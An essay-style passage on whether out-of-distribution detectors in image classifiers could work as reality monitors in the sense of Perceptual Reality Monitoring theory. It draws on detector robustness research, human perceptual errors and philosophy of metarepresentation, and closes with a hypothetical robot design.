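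Someone can also alter a familiar image to deceive the classifier without trying to deceive the detector. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 detectors could identify such images. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, softmax confidence separated them from unaltered images with an AUROC of only 0.04, because the network's confidence was usually higher on the altered images. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.9995 on the same images but only 0.53 on images altered in a different way, so its success depended on how the alteration changed the features.

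### What a certificate guarantees

Testing can find small changes to an input that deceive a detector, but it can't rule out others. A certificate is a proof that the detector's score stays within a limit for every change up to a given size. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) prove an upper limit on softmax confidence for all images within a distance $\epsilon$ of an unfamiliar one.

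They compute the limit by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives $u_{kl}$, an upper limit on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. The confidence then satisfies

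$$\text{confidence} \leq \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, confidence cannot exceed $1/(1 + 9e^{-1}) = 0.23$. If the limit is 5, the bound is 0.94, which rules out almost nothing. The ranges of possible values tend to widen from layer to layer, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train the network to keep them narrow around a large set of outlier images. For one picture of a chimpanzee, they prove that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.01.

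Using these limits instead of the actual confidences gives a guaranteed AUROC. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, their preferred network has an ordinary AUROC of 0.86 and a guaranteed one of 0.42. A version that applies the penalty to every outlier raises the guaranteed AUROC to 0.54 but lowers the ordinary one to 0.70. The task is easier for a house-number classifier tested against CIFAR-100 photographs, and its guaranteed AUROC is 0.97.

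Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network and an ordinarily trained one both classify 90.1% of images correctly, but both are fairly shallow, which keeps the ranges narrow. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) compare the method with a better ordinary classifier in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. That classifier reaches 95.01%. The certified network, which they retrained on a different set of outliers, reaches 87.39%, so it makes about two and a half times as many errors.

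Their alternative leaves the classifier's design alone and adds a small certified network that estimates the probability $q$ that an image is familiar. With $K$ classes, the final probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = q\,p_{\text{classifier}}(y \mid x) + (1 - q)\frac{1}{K}$$

If the certificate shows that $q$ cannot exceed 0.3 near some unfamiliar image, the system's confidence with ten classes cannot exceed 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, even if the classifier's own confidence is 1. The system still has an accuracy of 94.99%. When the unfamiliar images are house numbers, its ordinary AUROC is 0.98 and its guaranteed AUROC is 0.53.

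The guarantee barely reduces accuracy, but it covers only unfamiliar images, so a small change to an image of a real sign could still make the system reject it. Meinke and colleagues add that no method of the time could prove a useful limit on FPR95, the figure an engineer with a fixed threshold would want. Däubener and Krueger (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, offer a guarantee closer to what a car needs. They compute a distance from an image within which the system's answer either stays the same or becomes uncertain.

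A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was calculated for. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for unfamiliar images that detectors would accept. Bitterwolf and colleagues' detector was vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or stretching the picture, which can alter many pixels by large amounts. Some other detectors accepted images just because they were a certain colour.

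### The errors that PRM explains

Michel traces several errors of human perception to wrong assumptions about noise. In blindsight, damage to the primary visual cortex reduces both signal and noise in the remaining visual activity, but the monitor is still calibrated to the old noise level.

In the earlier invented example of neural excitability, noise averaged 10 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 5, a stimulus added 15, and the monitor accepted anything above 20. If damage reduces all of this activity to 40% of its former level, noise averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and a stimulus raises the average to 10. That is still three standard deviations above the noise average, so the activity can support a good guess about the stimulus's location. But activity almost never reaches 20, so the monitor rejects nearly everything. Lowering its threshold to 8 would restore its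 former performance.

People make the opposite error at the edge of vision, where they more often report stimuli that aren't there and are overconfident in what they see. If the monitor assumes a standard deviation of 5 when the real figure is 10, noise alone passes the threshold of 20 about 16% of the time instead of 2%. Michel also allows that the monitor may be wrong about the shape of the noise distribution rather than the amount of noise.

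Two other errors concern how a signal behaves over time. Researchers can fit a contact lens with a tiny projector that keeps an image at the same place on the retina however the eye moves. The image usually soon fades from view. Objects in the world don't follow a person's gaze, so a monitor could reject the signal on that basis. Visual neurons also respond less to unchanging input, but a 2015 review that Michel cites concluded that this adaptation doesn't fully explain the fading.

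In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc disappears from view while a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it. One hypothesis is that the visual system mistakes the disc for a scotoma, a blind spot caused by damage to the retina, because both stay still while the scene moves. If so, the visual system is following a sensible rule, which is to ignore faults in the eye, but applying it wrongly to a disc that is on the screen throughout.

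A car could use the same rule. A speck of dirt on the lens and a stop sign carried over from an earlier frame both stay in the same place in the image as the car moves.

### Imagery taken for perception

*Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) reviews the cues that could distinguish imagery from perception. Imagery usually produces weaker and less precise activity in visual areas than perception does, and people can control imagery more freely. No single cue is decisive, since people with extremely vivid imagery still recognise it as imagery, and people correctly treat very faint real stimuli as real.

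Mistakes are most likely when these cues mislead. In Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, patients with more vivid imagery are more likely to hallucinate. The reverse mistake is the Perky effect, which the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky described in 1910. People who are imagining an object can mistake a faint picture of it in front of them for their own imagery. The effect disappears when the picture becomes clearer.

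In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) measured how imagery affects the detection of a faint stimulus. Participants watched flickering noise for two seconds, and on half the trials a striped pattern gradually appeared in it. In separate blocks, they imagined the same pattern, one at right angles to it, or nothing. They then reported whether a pattern had been on the screen and how confident they were. The analysis included 102 people in the first experiment and 111 in the second.

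Imagining the same pattern made people readier to report one. The criterion is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

and a lower value means a greater tendency to answer "present". It fell from 0.22 without imagery to 0.01 in the first experiment, and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second. Sensitivity ($d'$) did not reliably change. With a $d'$ of 2.5, the first shift would raise false alarms from about 7% to 10% and hits from 85% to 89%. Imagining the other pattern did not significantly shift the criterion in either experiment.

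This result could mean that imagery felt like perception, or only that participants became readier to answer "present". Confidence can help separate these explanations. Participants who knew that imagery was inflating their "present" answers should have demanded stronger evidence before giving one with confidence. The criterion for answering "present" would then have moved down while the confidence criteria on either side of it stayed in place. A shift of 0.21 would leave the "present" criterion 0.42 further from the upper confidence criterion than from the lower one. The estimated difference was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.22. In the second experiment, the same reasoning predicts a difference of 0.24, but the estimate was −0.14, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.15.

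The confidence criteria therefore moved with the decision, as if imagery had strengthened the perceptual signal. The simpler analyses of average confidence were inconclusive, so this claim depends mainly on this model. Many participants did suspect an influence afterwards: of the 51 who answered an open question after the first experiment, 24 thought imagery had affected what they saw and 8 thought it had not. In the second experiment, this general insight was unrelated to participants' insight on individual trials. PRM predicts roughly this, since a monitor's output should persist even when the person has reason to doubt it.

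The M-ratio did not differ significantly between trials with and without imagery. The ratio can stay the same even when imagery shifts every judgement towards "present", so a good M-ratio is not evidence that a system can tell imagery from perception.

### What the errors depend on

A detector that can be deceived can still be a candidate reality monitor, because PRM describes a mechanism that makes assumptions, and someone can arrange a situation in which those assumptions are false. One could object that a score isn't tracking anything about the world if an invisible change can reverse it. That standard is reasonable for a safety device, but it would also mean that people have no reality monitor, since a rotating grid can make a yellow disc seem to vanish.

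The opposite argument is that a monitor must be able to err, since many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent. At most, this makes the capacity for error necessary, not sufficient. An engineer can call it an error whenever a detector accepts a cow as in-distribution, but the detector might only be measuring, correctly, how strongly the features support a known class.

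The pattern of errors is more informative. The human errors that PRM cites depend on two cues to whether a signal came from the world: how far it stands above the expected noise and whether it moves as an outside object would. Detector errors mostly depend on the features that a network learned for its classes. A detector accepts stripes because they support "zebra" and a viceroy butterfly because it looks like a monarch, but it may reject a real sign in an unusual style. Deliberate changes to an image also exploit these features, but the resulting activity still comes from outside light. A reality monitor that only has to hold back internally generated signals could therefore accept that activity without making an error.

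Two cases would distinguish the patterns. If someone stuck a small, clear picture of a stop sign on the glass in front of the camera, a monitor that used the movement cue would reject it, because the picture would stay in the same place in the camera's view as the car moved. A detector of unfamiliar features would accept it. If a real stop sign were painted in unfamiliar colours, the monitor should accept it, but the detector might not.

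However, the comparison is uneven. Researchers search for a detector's worst errors with full access to the network, but nobody can search a human brain this way. If they could, they might find invisible changes that deceive people by exploiting learned features. PRM's defenders also selected the human errors because the theory explains them, and each error has rival explanations. For example, the shifts caused by noise and imagery are also consistent with an observer that has one decision process and no separate monitor.

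The detectors also had little opportunity to make human-like errors, because most of them score single photographs, which contain no information about movement or deliberate control. Their errors may therefore reflect the cues engineers gave them rather than what such a score could be trained to track. Machine errors can look more human when they depend on the strength of internal activity. Gemma-3-27B reported seeing an injected object more often as the injection grew stronger, much as vivid imagery makes hallucinations more likely in some patients.

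## Whether one number can represent a perceptual state

A detector that used better cues would still output a single number. A number that tracks a percept's reliability is not enough for PRM, which requires the monitor's output to be a metarepresentation, a representation of another representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, higher-order theories agree that a state is conscious because a metarepresentation is about it, or readily would be.

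A score can correlate with errors in a perceptual state without representing that state. In snow, a car's tyres slip more often and its classifier makes more mistakes, so slipping tyres are evidence that the classifier's label is wrong, but the slipping doesn't represent the label. A score must meet some further condition to represent a perceptual state, and philosophers disagree about what that condition is.

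### Covariation, function and use

The simplest account, on which a signal represents whatever it covaries with, counts far too many things as represented. The earlier snow detector would represent the classifier's errors, because a low score raises the probability of a wrong label from 16% to 30%, even though the detector takes no input from the classifier. Softmax confidence would simultaneously represent the clarity of the sign, the gap between the logits, the correctness of the label and the weather. Mahalanobis distance would represent unusual activity and unusual photographs equally. The account also leaves little room for misrepresentation, since anything that regularly produces a high score becomes part of what a high score represents.

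The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tied representation to function instead. Roughly, a signal represents what evolution, learning or a designer selected it to indicate. A fuel gauge's needle varies with both the amount of fuel and the load on the bolts that hold the tank, but it represents only the amount of fuel, because showing that is its function. If the needle sticks at "full" as the tank empties, it misrepresents how much fuel is left.

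Training gives softmax probabilities the function of indicating how likely each class is, given the photograph, so a probability of 0.976 for "yield" is about the sign. An engineer who uses the same number to predict mistakes gives it another function, indicating whether the label is right. Dretske regarded functions that come from people's purposes as conventional, so on that view the number represents the label's correctness for the engineer but not for the car.

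Engineers fit Mahalanobis distance to a hidden layer's typical features and keep using it because it flags unfamiliar inputs. Its function is therefore to indicate how unusual the layer's activity is, or how unusual the photograph that caused the activity is.

A second-order network such as ConfidNet is the strongest candidate for representing another representation. It is trained to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, so its function concerns how well the classifier's output fits the world. But if it learned to do this by detecting snow, it is unclear whether its output represents errors or snow. Similarly, frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in a pond are usually flies, and defenders of function accounts have long argued over whether the signal in the frog's visual system represents flies or small dark moving things.

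A third account looks at the system that consumes the signal. The signal represents whatever has to be the case for the consumer's response to succeed. Millikan's own theory combines this idea with function. Here the formula behind the score hardly matters, because softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and ConfidNet could each trigger any of these responses:

| Response to a low score | When the response succeeds | What the score is about |
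|---|---|---|
| Hand control to the driver | The road ahead is hazardous | The road |
| Ignore the label and consult a stored map | The label is wrong | The label |
| Clear the hidden features and recompute them from the current frame | The features do not fit the current scene | The perceptual state |

### Shea's argument from reward prediction errors

A metarepresentation can be simple. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that the brain's reward prediction error signal is one, although it is only an amount. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received a reward, such as fruit juice, about a second after a cue. Once the monkeys had learned the routine, the neurons fired more at the cue and did not respond to the juice. They also fired more when juice came without the cue. When the cue came without juice,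 they fired less at the moment the juice was due. The neurons therefore signal how far a reward departs from what the animal expected.

In the simplified model that Shea uses, the animal has an expected reward $V$ for each action. If an action brings the reward $r$, the prediction error and the new expectation are

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\delta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. An animal that expects 4 drops of juice and gets 6 has a prediction error of +2. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, its expectation rises to 4.2.

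Shea's argument has three premises. The first is that a signal is a metarepresentation if its correctness, or its satisfaction if it is an instruction, depends on the content of another representation. The second is that the expected reward is a representation. The third is that a prediction error of +2 is correct only if the expectation was 2 drops below the reward, and that it also instructs the system to raise the expectation in proportion. The argument doesn't require the animal to have a concept of expectation, but the signal must concern the other representation's content. A signal that the stop-sign pattern occupies 200 units would be about the pattern's form, so it would not meet this condition.

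By this argument, an ordinary classifier has metarepresentations during training. If the photograph shows a yield sign and the network gives that class a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.35 and 0.05, training computes errors of +0.4, −0.35 and −0.05 and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The errors stop when training ends, because nobody supplies the correct label when the classifier is used on the road. Shea notes that reward prediction errors occur in rodents and perhaps insects. If metarepresentation is this common, PRM must require something more for consciousness.

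The detectors' scores are weaker candidates for representing a perceptual state than the training errors are. Softmax confidence is part of the classifier's estimate of what the sign is, and doesn't compare that estimate with anything. Mahalanobis distance involves subtracting typical activity from present activity, so it measures how unusual the pattern is. If the features represent how an object looks, the distance could be said to concern content, but that content would be that the object looks unlike a typical yield sign, which is still about the object rather than the perceptual state.

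ConfidNet passes Shea's test, since an output of 0.35 is correct only if the classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.35. But the output represents the classifier's output, not the hidden features that stand for a red border. The comparator that Pasquali and colleagues built is closer to what PRM needs. If a scene were reconstructed from the features and the comparator subtracted it from the current video frame, the difference would concern what the features represent, and the frame would correspond to the juice.

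### Carruthers's first-order reading

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks researchers attribute metacognition too readily. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that a process is metacognitive only if it is about another mental process, and that being above that process in a control hierarchy is not enough. Their example is the brain system that checks unattended percepts and memories for relevance and competes for attention when it finds something important. It monitors what those states represent, such as a movement at the edge of vision, without representing the states themselves.

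Carruthers and Williams apply this to experiments in which monkeys seem to notice their own uncertainty. In one, a macaque judges which of two lines is longer. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a dull time-out, but the animal can also press a symbol that skips to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the judgement gets harder. Carruthers and Williams explain the skipping as an estimate of risk, in which the animal foresees that neither answer is likely to earn a reward and prefers to move on.

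Capuchin monkeys fit this explanation. They didn't use the skip symbol well when they chose between two items, but began to do so when they chose among six. Suppose a reward is worth 1, a time-out is worth −0.5 and skipping is worth 0. Guessing between two items is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, so a guesser should answer. Guessing among six is worth 0.17 − 0.42 = −0.25, so a guesser should skip. This calculation uses only rewards and time-outs, but it doesn't rule out metacognition, because a capuchin might sense its uncertainty in both tasks and act on it only when guessing is worth less than skipping.

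Carruthers and Williams also cite a 2019 study of autistic and non-autistic adults by Nicholson and colleagues. In both groups, performance on a skipping task barely correlated with the accuracy of explicit confidence judgements. The autistic participants made less accurate confidence judgements but were just as good at skipping. Carruthers and Williams accept that skipping could still draw on a separate, implicit kind of metacognition, but see little reason to believe that it exists.

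A car that hands over control when its score is low behaves much like the macaque, and the first-order reading fits it well. A softmax confidence of 0.5 could mean "this may be a stop sign", and a large Mahalanobis distance could mean "something unusual is ahead". Even a low ConfidNet output could mean "acting on signs like this turns out badly".

The same strategy works less well for Shea's prediction errors. A first-order reading of +2 might be that the action yielded 2 drops more than it usually does. Suppose the action always yields 6 drops, and the animal, still learning, expects 4. The signal is then +2 even though the action yielded its usual amount, so the first-order reading is false. The metarepresentational content, that the expectation was 2 drops too low, is still true, and the signal improves the expectation because it is true. The animal's learning therefore seems to depend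 on that content.

*Nonconceptual Metacognition* (Greely, 2023) defends a similar conclusion about reality testing, the ability to tell one's perceptions from imagination and memory. Someone can ask whether there is a horse nearby without having any image of one. Reality testing begins only when a horse image occurs, and Greely argues that the question is then what kind of experience it is.

Greely also considers whether the brain might keep imagination apart from perception by its wiring alone, without representing the difference. A car could do this by storing old features where the braking system never reads them, so it would never brake for a remembered sign and would need no score. Greely objects that human failures follow a psychological pattern. For example, people confuse faint sounds with imagined ones, but don't confuse an imagined song with an urge to bend an arm. Such errors look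 like misrepresentation rather than a broken connection, although a leak between two similar channels might also produce some of them.

### Proust's evaluation without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust agrees with Shea that simple signals can monitor a system's own cognition, but denies that they have to represent it. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she calls this kind of monitoring procedural metacognition. For Proust, a metarepresentation refers to the content of a first-order state and requires concepts, including a concept of oneself, whereas procedural evaluations "bear on first-order states" but "do not refer to them".

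They rely mostly on properties of the vehicle, the activity that carries a representation, such as how long an answer takes to arrive and how many alternatives the question brings to mind. For example, a name feels right if it comes quickly and without alternatives.

Some of Proust's evidence comes from children who monitor their memory before they can report on it. Three-year-olds who could skip items in a memory test did better on the items they accepted than on those they skipped. In another study, children of three and a half gave confidence ratings that were no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. But when they were right, they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence.

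Proust's *The Representational Structure of Feelings* also proposes a format for such evaluations. Each evaluation is the output of a comparator, a process that measures how far something departs from its expected value. The format includes a place ("here"), a time ("now" or "soon"), a positive or negative valence, an intensity from 0 to 1, and a disposition to act, but no term for a mental state.

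A detector fits this format surprisingly well, because its score supplies the intensity, its threshold the valence, and its alarm the action. Entropy resembles the cue about rival answers, since 2 raised to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of alternatives. That number is 2 for probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and about 1.1 for those of the clear yield sign. Mahalanobis distance also measures a property of the representational vehicle. ConfidNet is a less clear case, because it may use whatever the features represent, including snow.

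Greely disputes part of the evidence that human evaluations work this way. In a 1992 experiment by Reder and Ritter, people saw problems such as 23 × 27 and chose whether to recall the answer or calculate it. They tended to choose recall when the numbers were familiar, even if the problem was new, which suggests that the feeling of knowing came from the question. Greely replies that people may have correctly sensed that they had an answer in memory, even though that answer was wrong. For a detector, an engineer can settle this kind of dispute by checking the program's inputs.

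Shea later moved closer to Proust's vocabulary, arguing in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that a person's appreciation that a conclusion follows from its premises is a feeling, a form of procedural metacognition between first-order processes and second-order beliefs.

### Which percept the number is about

Neither Proust's format nor a score such as 0.31 can include the name of a state. This suggests an objection to every detector with a single output. A judgement needs a subject and a predicate, and a number can supply at most the predicate, so it can't indicate which percept is unreliable.

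One reply is that a detector refers to the layer it takes its input from, just as the fuel gauge refers to the tank it is wired to, whatever level it shows. This is correct as far as it goes, since many signals have a fixed subject that no part of the signal specifies.

A single score for a whole scene cannot show which of its objects are real. Suppose a real yield sign stands on the left of the road, while on the right the features still contain a stop sign from an earlier frame. A perfect monitor would give the yield sign 0.95 and the stop sign 0.05. A detector that averages these scores outputs 0.5, and it would output the same number if the stop sign were real and the yield sign left over. Taking the lowest score gives 0.05 in both cases.

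One number could in principle represent which of two signs is real. If each sign had its own digit, 10 could mean that only the left sign is real and 01 that only the right one is. This number would be a list of scores, with each digit's position showing which sign it refers to. The output therefore needs parts that vary separately with separate states, whether or not it is written as a single number.

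Separate scores for each region of the image would distinguish these two scenes, but they would fail if the old stop sign overlapped the real yield sign, or if one region contained a current colour and an outdated shape. Signs also move across the image as the car approaches, so the belief system would need to track which score belonged to which sign. Separate scores for each layer could mark the edges in an early layer as reliable and the stop sign in a later layer as unreliable, but each score would still cover both signs. Scoring every combination of five layers and 64 regions would require 320 scores per frame.

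Shea's prediction errors rely on timing to determine what they refer to. In the simplified model, the error concerns the expected reward of the action the animal has just chosen, so the same signal can be about different expectations at different moments. A car could similarly score objects one at a time, as Dietterich and Guyer suggest, with each score referring to the currently selected object. Once the car selected another object, the earlier score would lose its reference unless the software had stored it with a label for the first object.

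PRM's pointer is a label of this kind. It gives the address of a state along with the verdict, so the belief system can use the verdict later or combine it with others. Nine binary digits are enough to pick out any of 320 states. The address also matters in Michel's example of a robot whose sensors respond almost identically to red and blue. The robot's monitor points to the same address for both colours, so the robot forms the same belief about both, even if it knows that the surfaces differ. A reliability score alone could not explain why the colours seem the same to the robot.

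But Butlin and colleagues, who describe how PRM could work in a machine, give each layer a second network that outputs a single probability. They evidently accept a number whose reference depends on wiring. Their design would have trouble with the two signs, because one leftover stop sign would lower the score of everything else in its layer. Finer scores would reduce this problem, but their reference would still depend on wiring. The brain evidence may not decide between the two designs either. Michel expects prefrontal activity to show whether someone is conscious of a stimulus, but not necessarily what the stimulus is, and a set of fixed scores could produce much the same result.

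Fixed scores could also control belief directly. If the software multiplied each region's features by that region's score before passing them on, the belief system would receive the yield sign almost unchanged and hardly any of the stop sign. Carruthers and Williams would probably not call this metarepresentation. They point out that attention also strengthens some percepts and weakens others, yet nobody considers it a form of metacognition.

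### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the dispute is about what "metarepresentation" means. Shea and Proust could agree on everything a score responds to and causes, and still disagree about whether it is a metarepresentation, because only Proust requires concepts of mental states. PRM can use Shea's weaker sense, since Michel does not require the monitor to have a concept of perception. But PRM does need the evaluation to refer to a state, because the evaluation has to indicate which content the belief system should accept.

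Carruthers's disagreement with Shea is more substantial, and an experiment could help to settle it for a given machine. The experiment needs a case in which the percept is faulty but what it represents happens to be true, as when the car reaches a second stop sign while the pattern from the first is still active. Suppose the monitor gives that pattern a low score, and a stored map shows a stop sign at this corner. One car treats the low score as evidence that there is no sign, so it gives the map less weight and drives on. Another car discards the pattern, still relies on the map, and stops. The score is the same in both cars, but it works as a false claim about the road in the first and as a true claim about the car's own percept in the second.

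## What a detector would need to become a reality monitor

None of the detectors meets all five requirements for a reality monitor, and they fall short in different ways. In the table, "ConfidNet" refers to the earlier version, which takes the classifier's own features as input. "Comparator" refers to Pasquali and colleagues' design, which subtracts a network's reconstruction of its input from the actual input.

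| Detector | Several possible causes | Access to the activity | Verdict on the world now | Refers to a particular state | General belief system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, energy | No | Partly, through the logits | No, support for known labels | No | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Yes, usually one layer | No, rarity | Only to a whole layer | No |
| Density model of images | No | No | No, likelihood of the image | No | No |
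| GAN discriminator | Partly, real and synthetic images | No | Partly, source of the image | No | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | Partly, through the outputs | No, doubt about the label | No | No |
| ConfidNet | No | Yes | Partly, correctness of the label | Only to the classifier's answer | No |
| Comparator | No | Partly, through the reconstruction | Partly, fit with the input | Partly, one difference per input unit | No |

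A better scoring formula would not change the entries for causes and beliefs, because an ordinary classifier has no imagery to hold back and no beliefs to influence. The engineer also has to change the rest of the machine.

Suppose a robot arm sorts coloured blocks. Its camera network computes colour and shape features at each of 64 places on a table, and a detector uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far these features are from those of familiar blocks. If the distance is too large, the robot stops and calls an operator. The robot picks up red blocks correctly, and it stops when someone puts a toy dinosaur on the table.

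### Adding imagery and noise

The engineer first adds a planning module that can activate the camera network's features from the top down. To work out whether a red block would fit at the edge of the table, the module activates the features for "red" and "block" at that place. The circuits also add some noise, so the features are now

$$h = g(x) + v + n$$

where $g(x)$ is the response to the current frame, $v$ is imagery and $n$ is noise. The robot can now try out moves before making them, but it also reaches for blocks that it has only imagined. The Mahalanobis detector doesn't prevent this, because the features of an imagined red block are ordinary. To check that the robot now needs a monitor, the engineer can clear the table, trigger the imagery and see whether the arm moves.

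John Locke thought that people have an inner organ for monitoring their senses, and critics asked why a system that already detects the world would need one. Lau's *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?* suggests that perceptual neurons take a lot of resources, so the brain reuses them for imagining and remembering, which makes their activity ambiguous. An engineer with plenty of memory could avoid this ambiguity by storing imagery somewhere else.

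Even with shared features, the planning module could set a flag whenever it is active. The flag would identify periods of deliberate imagery perfectly without access to the features. But it would not respond to noise, and it could not show which features were imagined if the robot saw one block while imagining another.

### Training on causes instead of rarity

The engineer next trains a second-order network to estimate the probability that the activity has an external cause. Labels are easy to get in a workshop, where the engineer controls both the table and the imagery. Elsewhere, the robot could get them by touching things or moving its camera. The network receives the features, the activity of an earlier layer and the planning module's commands. It can also receive the old Mahalanobis distance, but that distance no longer determines the verdict.

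The robot should now stop reaching for imagined blocks and accept the dinosaur as real. It may still need the old detector to flag the dinosaur as something it has never gripped. The two-way test can check both changes, using familiar and unfamiliar objects that are either on the table or only in the features.

The engineer should also test the network on causes that were absent from training. A network that had only learned to recognise the planning module's commands would reject imagined blocks but accept a block carried over from an earlier frame. The network might also find blocks in the early layer and ignore the features it is supposed to monitor. To detect this, the engineer can change those features while keeping the early layer fixed, and see whether the score changes.

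### Attaching the score to a content

A single score isn't enough when the robot sees a blue block on a table and imagines a red one there too. The monitor therefore outputs, for each address, the probability that its content is perceived rather than imagined, such as 0.96 for the blue block at address 12 and 0.08 for the red block at address 47. The robot can then pick up the blue block while still planning with the red one.

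Addresses for whole objects would still be too coarse. If the robot imagines the blue block painted red, its shape is real but its redness is not, so colour and shape need separate addresses. This fits Michel's account, in which the monitor points to individual features.

The engineer can also test whether the output works as a pointer. The engineer replaces "blue" with "green" at address 12 after the monitor has accepted that address but before any other system reads it. The robot will then treat the block as green if the output is a pointer, or as blue if the monitor passed on a copy of the content.

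### Adjusting to changing noise

As the camera warms up, its noise increases. Suppose activity at an empty place averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a block raises the average to 8, and the monitor accepts anything above 5. The monitor then accepts noise at an empty place 0.13% of the time, so a phantom block appears somewhere on the table in about one frame in twelve. If the standard deviation doubles to 2, the monitor accepts noise 6.7% of the time, and the robot detects about four phantom blocks per frame.

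The engineer can have the robot close its camera shutter now and then to measure the noise, and keep the threshold three standard deviations above the average. The threshold then rises to 8, and noise again passes 0.13% of the time. But a real block now passes only 50% of the time, compared with 93% at the old threshold, because adjusting the threshold doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. Averaging four frames would restore the sensitivity if the noise were independent from frame to frame, but the robot would react more slowly.

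To check this step, the engineer can heat the camera and count phantom and missed blocks with the adjustment on and off. The shutter matters because a monitor that estimated noise from ordinary frames might adapt to things that are really there. For example, if a red lamp were always on, the monitor would treat the lamp's activity as background, and the robot would stop detecting the lamp.

PRM doesn't require this step, because Michel's monitor can rely on assumptions about noise. A robot that measured its noise accurately would avoid some of the errors that wrong assumptions cause in people, but that would not make it less of a reality monitor.

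### The urge to believe

The last step is to send the monitor's output to a general belief system. This system also receives statements from operators, stored maps and the results of the robot's own reasoning, and any belief it forms can affect any task. If the monitor accepts a perception of a red block as real, the robot can pick the block up, count it, mention it when asked or warn another robot about it. The engineer can check whether the system is this general by giving the robot a task it was never trained to do with blocks.

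PRM also requires a strong disposition to accept the monitor's verdict, which is different from giving that verdict a lot of weight. Lau gives the example of five friends who say it is raining and a weather website that shows no rain. A person would probably disregard the website as wrong. But at a magic show, the performer still seems to have vanished, even to someone who knows the performer is hiding.

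Suppose the belief system adds up all its evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that something is true. The monitor contributes +4 for "there is something red", and five reliable operators who deny it contribute −2 each. The total is −6, or odds of about 400 to 1 against. If the monitor had contributed −4 and one operator −2, the total would be the same. A robot that kept only the total would have no record that the block looked red.

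Michel's robot, which follows a thought experiment of Lau's, keeps such a trace. Noise can activate its colour sensors when no colour is present, and the monitor sometimes accepts this activity. Michel imagines the robot saying that it knows nothing red is there, but adding, "I still have the urge to believe that there's something red." The block robot would have to respond the same way after the engineer inserted the features of a red block, the monitor accepted them, and the operators truthfully said that no block was there.

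The sentence alone would be weak evidence, because a programmer could write it into the robot and a language model could learn it from human descriptions of illusions. The urge should also affect behaviour. Phillips and Brown describe Lau's "assertoric force" as a tendency to believe a percept, which a person has to actively inhibit when they know the percept is false. The block robot might therefore start to reach for the red block when it had to act quickly, and hold back when it had time to use what the operators had said. If the operators' statements were deleted, the belief in a red block should return at once.

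The urge should also disappear if the monitor can no longer detect the signal. The engineer could test this by blocking the monitor's output for red only and leaving the red features active. The reports, the hasty reaching and the returning belief should disappear for red and remain for blue. If the robot still reported an urge, the report would have some other source.

Reality monitoring differs from abstaining or raising an alarm. When an ordinary detector's score falls below its threshold, the system withholds a label or stops, so if imagery set off the alarm, the robot would halt every time it planned a move. A low score from a reality monitor only keeps the imagined block out of the robot's beliefs about the table, and planning continues. A high score has an effect too, inclining the robot to believe something specific. When an operator corrects Michel's robot, it changes its conclusion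 but keeps that inclination, whereas nothing similar remains after an operator overrides an alarm.

It is less clear why an engineer would want this stubbornness. A robot that weighed all its evidence correctly would make better decisions than one that had to resist false percepts. Stubbornness might make it harder for an operator to persuade a robot to drive through a wall, but the robot could get the same protection from bad information by giving its camera more weight. PRM includes the stubborn disposition mainly because human experience has it, so this requirement has the weakest engineering case.

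### A monitor without labels

The block robot depends on an engineer who knows which blocks are imaginary. Kawato and Cortese (2021) argue in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* that a brain has no such teacher. A GAN's discriminator needs someone to label its training data as real or false, and in their view, assuming that a brain contains such a labeler amounts to assuming a homunculus, a little person inside who already knows the answer.

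Their model consists of many modules, each with two parts. An inverse model infers causes from sensory activity, for example a red block from a patch of red. A generative model works the other way and predicts the activity that those causes would produce. If $x_i$ is module $i$'s bottom-up estimate, $\hat{x}_i$ its top-down prediction and $\delta_i$ its error in predicting reward, the module's total error is

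$$e_i^2 = \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + w\,\delta_i^2$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the reward error. A softmax then converts the errors into "responsibility signals":

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(-e_i^2/\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j^2/\sigma^2)}$$

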